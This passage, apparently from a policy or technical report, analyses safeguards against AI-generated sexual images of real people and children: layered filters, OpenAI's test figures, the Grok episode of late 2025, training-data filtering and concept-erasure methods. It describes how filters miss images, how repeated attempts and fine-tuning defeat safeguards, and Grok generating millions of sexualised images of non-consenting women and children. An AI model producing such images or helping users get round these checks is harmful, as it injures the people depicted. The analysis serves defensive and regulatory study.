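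For images of children, providers can also compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Runway, which makes video and image models, describes this check in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, along with a classifier for material that nobody has catalogued. The classifier is necessary because a newly made fake doesn't match any existing fingerprint.

The output filter examines the finished picture, so it can catch a nude however the user worded the request. But it can miss images its developer didn't build it to detect. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some detectors of child abuse images combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. These can miss abuse when the nudity is not explicit or the child's face is out of view. Similarly, a filter for images of adults that detects only exposed intimate parts would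 pass a fake of the colleague in her underwear, which English law treats as an intimate image.

Account monitoring looks for patterns over time, since twenty refused requests about the same photograph are stronger evidence of misuse than one. Runway permanently bans the accounts of users who try to make sexual content involving children. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes wider monitoring across the service, though it mentions suspending accounts only in its section on biological risks. Such monitoring often comes too late to protect the first victim. OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark in its pictures, which may help trace a leaked fake to the service that made it.

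### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI reported how many forbidden pictures the prompt check and the image check for ChatGPT Images 2.0 would each have stopped. The company used 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden images of many kinds, including sexual ones. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and took the consensus. OpenAI ran the same prompts, some more than once, in a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons about a request before drawing.

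| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |

If the two checks made mistakes independently, about 20 pictures would have got past both in standard mode. The actual number was 27, so a picture that got past one check was more likely to get past the other.

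OpenAI had trained the thinking mode to turn a forbidden request into a harmless one, and it produced less than a third as many forbidden pictures per attempt as the standard mode. But almost the same share of attempts got past the whole system, 0.87 per cent in standard mode and 0.84 per cent in thinking mode, because the forbidden pictures that remained were harder for the filters to catch. A provider therefore can't estimate the value of a new layer by multiplying success rates, because the new layer may mostly stop requests that the old ones would have stopped anyway.

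The September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives separate results for sexual prompts. Forbidden pictures got through on 0.52 and 1.04 per cent of these prompts for the two new models, compared with 2.07 per cent for the older version. The percentages fit a test of only 193 prompts, with one, two and four failures, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The company has since added a card for Images 2.6 to its *Deployment safety* page.

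Neither the April nor the September card gives a separate rate for sexual images of real people. The September card puts "compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category with religious satire and jailbreak attempts. Neither card reports how often the filters block lawful requests.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Users could ask Grok's public account on X to alter photographs of real people, and it posted the results publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the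 nine days before.

Conger and her colleagues at The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find images containing women and the other to classify whether they were sexual. The journalists checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from an overlapping 11-day period. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, which suggests a total of about three million.

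The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and children, and the group counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Other researchers used different definitions. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of its sample, according to Computer Weekly. The researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share at 85 per cent, according to TechSpot. None of these figures measures how many images were illegal or made without consent, though even the lowest implies abuse on a very large scale.

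CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This treats the estimate as a minimum, and some pictures of children in swimwear may not meet the legal definition of such material.

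The Times article links to a freely available object detector and to OpenAI's moderation tool. If a newspaper could use software of this kind to sort half a million pictures after Grok had posted them, X could have run a similar check before they were posted, though this would have blocked some lawful swimwear pictures. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

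The company tightened its controls in stages. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January, Grok's account had posted that "lapses in safeguards" needed urgent fixing. On 8 January, X limited image creation through that account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Futurism, which dates the change to 9 January, notes that paying users could still undress strangers in images. On 14 January, X announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images in the rest of Grok wherever they are illegal, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports.

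After X restricted Grok's public account, where everyone could see the abuse, the account largely ignored requests for bikinis, though Conger and colleagues found that it still drew women in some other close-fitting clothes. Users could still make sexual content in private on Grok's separate app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app still undressed real people.

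Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). An ordinary text check could have stopped these requests, because they stated the lack of consent.

Regulators have been slower. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026 and narrowed it on 14 October to the company's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reached no provisional finding by then. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because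 the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation. The private use that X left open in January therefore falls outside this case.

The European Union opened its case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. She had found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Other governments acted faster. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok early in the year, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

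### An illustrative filter

Even a provider that takes far more care than X did faces a difficult trade-off between stopping abusive requests and allowing lawful ones. A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the abusive requests, so it stops 9,500 and misses 500. It also blocks 1 per cent of the 9,990,000 lawful requests, or 99,900. Because abusive requests are so rare, more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are lawful.

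The provider could make the filter more lenient. If it caught 90 per cent of abuse and wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of everything else, it would stop only 9,990 lawful requests but miss 1,000 abusive ones. Many people would accept a lot of wrongful blocks to prevent one fake image, because a student whose picture of a classical statue is blocked loses a few minutes, while the woman in a fake image can't undo the harm. But the student is a customer who may complain or leave, whereas the woman may never have used the service and may not know that it produced a picture of her.

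OpenAI's users create more than three billion images a week, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. That is about 430 million a day, 43 times as many as in the example. At the stricter filter's invented rates, a service of that size would miss about 21,000 abusive requests a day and wrongly block about 4.3 million lawful ones.

### Repeated attempts

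A user whose request fails can try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts | 5% chance each time | 1% chance each time | 0.5% chance each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 22% |
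| 100 | 99% | 63% | 39% |

Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a request will often produce the same refusal, so persistence alone achieves less than the table suggests, while a user who learns from each refusal may do better. But a low failure rate per request does not guarantee that a determined user will fail.

Account monitoring helps most against repeated attempts. If the service closes an account after three blocked requests, a user whose requests each have a 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter has only a 14 per cent chance of getting a picture before losing the account. The rule can also close lawful users' accounts, because the filter sometimes blocks their requests by mistake. Someone who makes 100 lawful requests, each with a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful block, has about an 8 per cent chance of reaching three blocks. A provider can reduce the risk of wrongful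 closure by having a person review the account first, or by counting only the most serious requests. A banned user can sometimes open a new account, so the rule works better where accounts are hard to replace.

### Filters and refusals on a private computer

A filter published beside a model's weights works only if the person running the model chooses to use it. A school that sets up an image tool for its pupils, or a business that offers the model to the public and has legal duties of its own, has good reason to keep the filter on, but a man who wants a fake nude of his colleague does not. Even people with harmless aims may turn the filter off if it blocks their work or slows their computer. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that its safety classifier can take a lot of time and computing power.

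A published image model may lack other parts of the hosted service. If the developer publishes only the image model, users don't get the language model that read and refused requests. Nobody monitors accounts either, so users can try as many times as they like.

Unlike a separate filter, refusal training changes the image model's own weights. An image model usually can't reply in words, but its developer can train it to answer a forbidden request with a harmless picture. This can stop a casual user who would have deleted a filter, because there is no separate program to switch off.

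OpenAI's comparison of its two modes gives a rough idea of what such training could achieve alone, although the company tested a hosted system and many kinds of forbidden image. With filters in place, the extra training made almost no difference to the final result. Without filters, it would have cut the share of attempts that gave users a forbidden image from 22 per cent to 6.7 per cent. That is a large reduction for a single attempt, but if attempts were independent, a user who made ten would still have an even chance of getting at least one forbidden image. Anyone who holds the weights can also try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

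## Leaving sexual images out of the training data

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can leave sexual images out of the training data, so that the model never learns what an unclothed body looks like. But the developer first has to find them in a collection too large for anyone to look through.

### Scores and thresholds

The developer starts with a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell sexual pictures from others. It gives each picture in the training data a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pictures that look more sexual. The developer sets a threshold, drops every picture that scores above it and trains the image model on the rest.

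The classifier misses some sexual pictures and wrongly flags some that aren't sexual, and the threshold determines which mistake is more common. Suppose a collection holds a billion pictures, 30 million of them sexual. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Sexual pictures missed | Harmless pictures lost | Sexual share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% (600,000) | 10% (97 million) | 0.07% |
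| 0.5 | 10% (3 million) | 2% (19 million) | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 40% (12 million) | 0.2% (2 million) | 1.2% |

Even the strictest threshold misses 2 per cent of the 30 million sexual pictures, which leaves 600,000 in the training data. It also removes more than three harmless pictures for every sexual one. Most of the harmless pictures removed probably show people, since a picture of a swimmer is easier to mistake for a sexual picture than one of a bridge.

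The choice of classifier matters as much as the threshold. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran four classifiers over the same 7.9 million pictures to find unsafe material, including nudity and violence. One classifier flagged 1.2 per cent of the pictures and another 12.8 per cent. A developer who reports removing "all" unsafe images has removed only those that its classifier recognised.

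### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known attempt at this kind of filtering came in November 2022, three months after Stability AI introduced its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a new version trained on web pictures from which the company had filtered adult content. The filter's threshold was 0.1, which Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue page for the next version, calls "conservative".

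Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the purpose was to protect children. He thought an open model could not safely contain both children and sexual material. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," he wrote to users, as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", means sexual and other explicit material.) Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology* that some users accused the company of censorship. Mostaque replied that they could add sexual material back by fine-tuning, and that adding something to a model was much easier than taking it out.

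Users also complained that the new version was worse at drawing people, and the company acknowledged this within weeks. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. Pictures of buildings, landscapes and wildlife had improved.

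For version 2.1, Stability AI trained the model further with the threshold raised to 0.98, so that the filter dropped only pictures the classifier rated almost certain to be sexual. The company reported better anatomy and hands. The looser filter may not explain all of the improvement, because version 2.1 also had more data and more training. But the episode shows how a strict threshold can unintentionally damage a model's ability to draw clothed people.

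The filtering partly worked. Kamachee and colleagues write that people who wanted sexual images found version 2.0 unhelpful, though researchers later showed that the version 2 models could still produce some. The company appears to have resumed training on sexual material the following year.

### What developers disclose now

Several recent developers describe this kind of filtering, some in much more detail than others. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a technical report on a model that generates and edits pictures, is unusually exact. It gives a threshold of 0.1 for sexual images at every stage of training, while the limits on watermarks and poor visual quality become stricter in later stages. Together, all the filters and the removal of duplicates cut about 10 billion captioned pictures to 1.3 billion. The paper gives no separate figure for sexual pictures.

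*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) has only one sentence on its ready-made classifier for "potentially inappropriate" pictures and gives no threshold. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of faster image models, used a threshold of 0.2 and kept more than 90 per cent of a collection that others had already filtered. It also notes that developers usually don't disclose much about their training data. Thresholds from different developers are hard to compare because a score of 0.2 may mean quite different things in different classifiers.

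Black Forest Labs removes several categories of nude and pornographic pictures before training, as well as known child abuse material, which it identifies with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation. The company says that a model can reproduce harmful material from its training data and can also combine lawful material into an unlawful picture. Only the second reason explains why a developer would remove lawful pictures of consenting adults.

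European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers FLUX 3, which the company trained on more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. The summary describes both collections as "safety-filtered". Its section on removing illegal content has one sentence about filtering and a link to the company's general policy.

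That is enough to complete the form, because the European Commission's template requires only a general description and does not require trade secrets. It also covers only illegal content. Most pictures of nude adults are lawful, so a developer could complete the section without revealing whether it had removed any. To judge whether a developer's data cleaning is an adequate safeguard under the new European ban, a regulator will need the classifier, the threshold and an estimate of how much the filter missed.

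Some indirect evidence suggests that developers have been paying attention to nudity. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year, with hate and self-harm rising fastest, but nudity stayed flat. The researchers think this fits a pattern of developers filtering sexual material and leaving other categories largely alone. Safeguards added after the main training could also have contributed.

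### A controlled test of cleaner data

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of filtering, because they differ in many other ways. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the training pictures. They asked each version for 10,000 images, using requests that mostly tried to elicit something unsafe, and had a classifier judge the results. With about 8 million training pictures, they found:

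| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Of the nine categories, nudity and sexual content tracked the training data most closely. This makes sense because a model needs training images of something like a nude body to produce one well, while whether a scene is humiliating depends more on context. Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. Harmless requests produced unsafe pictures only about 1 per cent of the time, whatever the training data.

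The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6 per cent unsafe output when mixed into 8 million others, and 26.2 per cent in a set of 1 million. So the 600,000 sexual pictures that got past the strictest threshold in the invented example may be less of a problem than they sound, since they make up only 0.07 per cent of what remains. But even a small share can do harm, as about two fifths of the whole rise had already happened when the unsafe share reached 1.2 per cent, roughly what the most lenient threshold would leave.

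Even the model trained on no flagged pictures produced unsafe ones 16.6 per cent of the time, and requests for nudity accounted for more of these than any other category. In case the classifier had missed too many unsafe training pictures, the researchers removed everything that any of four classifiers had flagged and trained again. The rate fell only to 13.6 per cent. These training pictures were computer-generated, and when the researchers switched to real photographs, the rate rose to 23.1 per cent. They suspect that the model combines safe elements into unsafe pictures.

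Some of the remainder also depends on the text encoder, the component that turns the user's words into numbers the image model can use. Developers usually use one that someone else has already trained, so filtering the image model's training pictures doesn't change it. Replacing the encoder with one trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6 per cent.

Developers can also accidentally undo part of the benefit. Many finish a model with a short round of training on especially attractive pictures. When the researchers did this using only pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe, the cleanest model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. It was still safer than the version trained on the most unsafe pictures, which reached 32.2 per cent after the same extra training. The researchers suggest that this training made the model more capable and realistic in general.

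These rates cover violence, weapons and other subjects besides nudity, and the classifiers did not check whether a picture showed a real person. The researchers warn against reading the results as a measure of illegal images. Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which also supplied computing power and has a commercial interest in filtering. But the paper's conclusion that filtering alone is insufficient does little to serve that interest.

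### Removing children from the data

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied what happens when a developer tries to remove a whole class of subject from the training data. They chose children because child-safety organisations recommend removing images of children from training data that contains adult sexual material. The researchers could not test for abuse images for legal and ethical reasons, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. The filter removed children but not glasses, so the model had to combine a subject mostly missing from its training data with an object that was still there.

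They first compared more than 20 automated ways to find children in captioned pictures. The best found 93.9 per cent of the pictures that showed a child, but it also flagged 35 per cent of those that didn't. Nearly two-thirds of the pictures it flagged in the test sample contained no child. A miss rate of about 6 per cent would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions.

The researchers then trained image models from scratch on two collections, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures, using each with and without the filter. The filter removed about 27 per cent of each collection, and they estimate that it left roughly 10,000 pictures of children in the smaller one and 519,000 in the larger. Human raters judged whether the images the models generated showed a child in glasses.

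Filtering made such pictures only slightly harder to get. A user needed at most 12 attempts with the smaller filtered model, and 9 with the larger, for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of a little over one in five. The children also looked about seven years older than those from the unfiltered models, which suggests that the filtered models relied partly on what they had learned from images of adults.

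After further training on ordinary pictures of children, the smaller model needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the larger model needed no more. The children still looked about three years older. Filtering also made no significant difference once the researchers adapted a model to a particular child's appearance, though that part of the study was small.

Better detection would not have solved this. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a character that an existing model could not have seen in training, the Pokémon cat Sprigatito, which first appeared later. No description they tried produced the character. After further training on pictures of it, the model drew the cat wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped, so they repeated the test with the name's letters scrambled. The model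 then succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. They are right about open-weight models if the safeguard has to withstand someone willing to train the model. Their own standard is even stricter, requiring that restoring the subject take about as much work as training from scratch. But many people use a model without training it further, and for them a filtered open-weight model is as limited as a closed one. The cartoon cat was also easy to restore because it has one fixed design, unlike human bodies, which vary enormously.

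The filter had side effects. With the larger collection, the model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds had a child in them. Requests for a mother produced older women. A detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others.

The study is indirectly relevant to nude pictures of adults. The researchers filtered people by age, and a teenager's face differs only gradually from an adult's, so a model can come close to the missing subject by learning from the remaining images. An unclothed body differs more from a clothed one, so removing nudity may work better against someone who only types requests. The study is also an imperfect proxy for abuse images, because it tests faces and glasses, while those images may show no face and involve bodies in ways that no harmless substitute can represent. The training sets were also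 much smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers expect larger sets to make a filtered subject easier to produce.

### Which ability to weaken

To prevent a fake nude of the colleague, a developer can try to weaken the model's ability to draw either unclothed bodies or a particular person. The drastic solution is to remove people from the training data altogether. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier project that did so. Its makers could not get the finished model to draw anyone, so few customers would want it.

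A less drastic option is to remove pictures whose captions name a celebrity or politician, so that the name alone would no longer produce the face. Something like this happened by accident with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its new text encoder had learned from data with fewer celebrities, according to Mostaque, and Meyer reports that pictures of them became harder to make. But lawful satire needs recognisable politicians, and some developers work hard to keep famous people in. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes checking captions against about five million subjects from Wikipedia so that rare ones, including actors and athletes, would not be lost.

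Removing names would not help the colleague, because her name is probably not in the training data and the man supplies her face in a photograph. To protect her, a developer would have to weaken the model's ability to preserve a person's appearance when editing a picture, which is one of the main things customers want from it. Developers deliberately train for this ability. *HiDream-O1-Image* describes checking that each set of reference pictures shows the same person or object, so that the model learns from matching examples.

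Removing nudity from the training data protects famous and unknown women alike, wherever the face comes from. It is therefore the better choice for preventing synthetic intimate images of adults, even though it makes the model less useful to artists, performers and health educators. But a model trained on swimwear advertisements may still produce fake images of people in underwear, which English law also covers. A stricter threshold would remove more swimwear pictures but also more ordinary pictures of people, which is what went wrong with version 2.0.

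To protect children, Thorn and its partners advise developers to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual material. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. A developer can separate the two by removing either the pictures of children or the sexual material. Creţu and colleagues removed the pictures of children, partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". But removing only those pictures does nothing to protect the colleague, since the model can still draw nude adults.

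Removing sexual images of adults from the training data helps protect both children and identifiable adults, and the resulting model can still depict children, for example in a school textbook. Stability AI took this approach with Stable Diffusion 2.0. A company that wants to serve adult performers can't do this and would have to remove images of children instead. It would then need another way to protect identifiable adults, such as consent checks on a hosted service.

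## Erasing a concept from a trained model

Once a model can draw unclothed bodies, leaving sexual images out of the training data would mean training a replacement, which takes a lot of computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 hours of processor time. Concept erasure takes much less. The developer alters the trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, and tries to leave everything else unchanged. The quickest methods take less than a minute and need only the subject's name.

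### Erasure and unlearning

Unlearning is the wider family of methods meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Let A(D) be the model that training produces from a collection of pictures D, and let F be the pictures in D that the developer wants the model to forget. Strict unlearning should turn A(D) into a model indistinguishable from A(D − F), the model that the same training would have produced without those pictures. A photographer who withdraws ten pictures from a collection could reasonably ask for this, because the pictures in F are known.

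Nobody has such a list for nudity. Gandikota and colleagues point out that a model may have learned what nudity looks like from a large and unknown part of its training data. Erasure therefore counts as successful if the model produces no recognisable nudes, whatever its training data contained.

A method can meet one of these goals and miss the other. Friedrich and colleagues' cleanest model still produced some unsafe pictures, apparently by combining safe elements, so even perfect unlearning would not guarantee that a model stops producing nudes. After erasure, a model may also draw no nudes on request while its weights still hold most of what it needs to draw them.

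### Training the model away from a concept

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion. It reverses the guidance that image models use in ordinary generation. At each step, the network estimates the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the user's request and once without it. The difference between the two estimates shows which way the request pulls the picture, and guidance adds a multiple of that difference. Erasure subtracts it:

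target = e(x,t) − k[e(x,c,t) − e(x,t)]

- x is a half-finished picture that still contains noise.
- t is the step in the process, which tells the network how much noise to expect.
- c is the text that names the concept, here "nudity".
- e(x,t) is the original model's estimate of the noise when it receives no text.
- e(x,c,t) is its estimate when it receives the text c.
- k is a positive number that sets the strength of the erasure.

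The developer uses a frozen copy of the original model to calculate the target, and trains a second copy to output that target as its estimate when given the word "nudity". The second copy generates the half-finished pictures used in training, so the developer doesn't have to collect any nude images. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps.

A real estimate contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose e(x,t) = (2, 1) and e(x,c,t) = (3, 4). The word "nudity" changes the estimate by (1, 3), which is the concept's direction. With k = 1, the target is (2, 1) − (1, 3) = (1, −2). The second copy starts identical to the first, so its estimate is also (3, 4), and its squared error is (3 − 1)² + (4 + 2)² = 40. Training adjusts its weights to reduce that error.

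With k = 3, the target is (2, 1) − (3, 9) = (−1, −8). The second number moves furthest because the word affected it most, but the first number moves too. If the first number also helps the model draw bare arms, a larger k will make the model worse at drawing them.

Gandikota and colleagues derive the formula from a goal: the new model should produce a picture x with a probability proportional to P(x)/P(c|x)ᵏ. P(x) is the picture's probability under the original model, and P(c|x) is the probability that the concept c describes it. If two pictures were equally likely at first, but one has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the word "nudity" and the other a 10 per cent chance, the second becomes nine times as likely as the first with k = 1 and 729 times as likely with k = 3. Training only approximates this goal, because it corrects the model's outputs for a single word.

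The developer also has to choose which weights to train. Some layers link the words of a request to parts of the picture. Changing only these layers mostly affects requests that name the concept, which is suitable for erasing an artist's style. But image models often produce nudity when the request does not mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues recommend changing the other layers to erase nudity.

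They also wrote that nobody could get around their method, even with access to the weights. That claim has not held up, because later fine-tuning can undo the erasure, as *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) discusses.

### Solving for the new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaces gradual training with a single calculation that changes only the layers linking words to images. A text encoder first turns a word into a list of numbers, c. Each of these layers then multiplies c by a table of weights, W, and the rest of the network uses the result, Wc, to draw.

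The developer writes two lists, E for the concepts to erase and P for the concepts to preserve, and looks for the table W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ over E of ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ over P of ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

W₀ is the old table, and vᵢ is the output that the developer wants for concept i. For nudity, vᵢ is whatever the old table gave for an empty request. The double bars with a small 2 mean that one squares each number in the list and adds the squares up. The first sum is therefore the error on the erased concepts, and the second is the damage to the preserved ones. A least-squares problem like this has an exact solution:

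W = (Σ over E of vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ over P of W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ over E of cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ over P of cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so vcᵀ is a table. The superscript −1 means the inverse of the second bracket.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the old table leaves every list unchanged. Let "nudity" be (1, 0), "landscape" (0, 1) and the empty request (0, 0). The developer wants to erase nudity and preserve landscape. Nudity adds nothing to the first bracket, because its desired output is (0, 0), and landscape adds a table with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The second bracket is the table with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is its own inverse. So W has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), which turns nudity into (0, 0) and leaves landscape at (0, 1).

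The word "swimwear", at (1, 1), is on neither list and shares something with both words. The new table turns it into (0, 1), the same output as for "landscape", so a user who asks for swimwear would get a beach with no people on it.

The developer can try to fix this by adding swimwear to the list of preserved concepts. The first bracket then has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the second has (2, 1) and (1, 2), and W has the rows (⅓, ⅓) and (0, 1). Swimwear recovers to (⅔, 1), but landscape shifts to (⅓, 1) and nudity partly returns, at (⅓, 0). No table can meet all three requirements, so the calculation spreads the error equally among them. The lists of numbers that represent words in real models are hundreds long, which leaves more room to separate one word from another, but related words still overlap.

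If the lists contain only a few concepts, the second bracket may have no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which describes a successor to the method, includes a third term in the sum. This term guarantees an inverse and also helps preserve other concepts.

### Other families, and the methods of 2026

Many later methods change fewer weights or use harder training examples. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares thirteen methods. One of them, SalUn, uses unsafe pictures to find the weights most responsible for a concept, then retrains those weights to link the concept with safe pictures. AdvUnlearn trains against prompts that researchers design to bring the concept back. The newer STEREO alternates between finding such prompts and erasing the concept again. *Receler* (2023) adds small erasers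 to the layers that link words to images and trains them towards the same kind of reversed target as Erased Stable Diffusion.

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and steer each image as the model generates it. Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts the concept's direction at every step of generation. *Concept Corrector* (2025) checks the partly generated image for the unwanted concept and corrects it before generation continues. Chen and colleagues consider steering unsuitable for open-weight models because users can easily remove it, as they can a separate filter.

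Most of these methods were designed for the Stable Diffusion models of 2022. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) presents BLOCK, a method intended to work on larger and newer designs too. BLOCK replaces a layer that the text must pass through to reach the image network. The new layer splits each word into separate features, only 32 of which are active at once. To erase a concept, the developer finds the features that its name activates and redirects them to give the output of an empty request. Preparing the new layer takes 10 to 100 minutes, and each erasure after that takes about a second.

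Kumar and colleagues call the change persistent because there is no added part for a user to detach. That is an advantage over steering, but it doesn't help much if the original model is already public.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, start from pictures instead of words. They paired 109 nude pictures with edited copies that show the same person, pose and scene with clothes added. They then covered each nude picture in noise and trained the model to produce the clothed version from it, both with a caption and without text. A further term in the training keeps the model's handling of the clothed pictures close to the original model's. When asked for a nude, the trained model usually produces clothes or a blur.

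### How researchers count nudity

Published results depend heavily on what each paper counts as a nude. *Erased but Recoverable* and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) use the same automatic detector and confidence threshold. *Erased but Recoverable* counts only exposed buttocks, female breasts and female genitals, so an image of a naked man facing the viewer would not count as a failed erasure. *Beyond Text Prompts* also counts male bodies, feet, armpits and bellies, so an image of a barefoot child on a beach could count as one.

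Xiang and colleagues found that the detector also flagged armour, puppets and abstract textures. They combined it with a model that answers questions about pictures, and counted only recognisable explicit anatomy. For the same model edited with Erased Stable Diffusion, the failure rate on ordinary requests was 21.2 per cent using the detector alone and 2.5 per cent under the new rule.

Xiang and colleagues set the new rule's thresholds on 83 labelled pictures. It raised no false alarms on these but missed four of the 19 nudes, and a rule usually does worse on pictures it was not tuned on. The rule also does not flag pictures of people in underwear, which English law covers, or check whether a picture shows a real person.

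Test results also depend on the prompts used. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes a typical set of tests, with 4,703 public prompts on many unsafe subjects, 1,000 hostile prompts, and 142 prompts that researchers tailor to each edited model. A method can do very well on the first set and badly on the other two.

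### How far nudity fell

Gandikota and colleagues tested Erased Stable Diffusion on those 4,703 public prompts, generating one picture for each. The original model produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and the erased model produced 134, or 83 per cent fewer. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data, produced 417. By this measure, a short round of erasure reduced nudity more than costly data filtering did, although the two models differed in other ways too.

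Stronger settings removed more nudity but also made the model less accurate on ordinary objects. With k at 1, the method removed 83 per cent of the nudity, and accuracy on ten kinds of ordinary object fell by 7 per cent. With k at 3, it removed 88 per cent and accuracy fell by 14 per cent. With k at 10, it removed 92 per cent and accuracy fell by 34 per cent.

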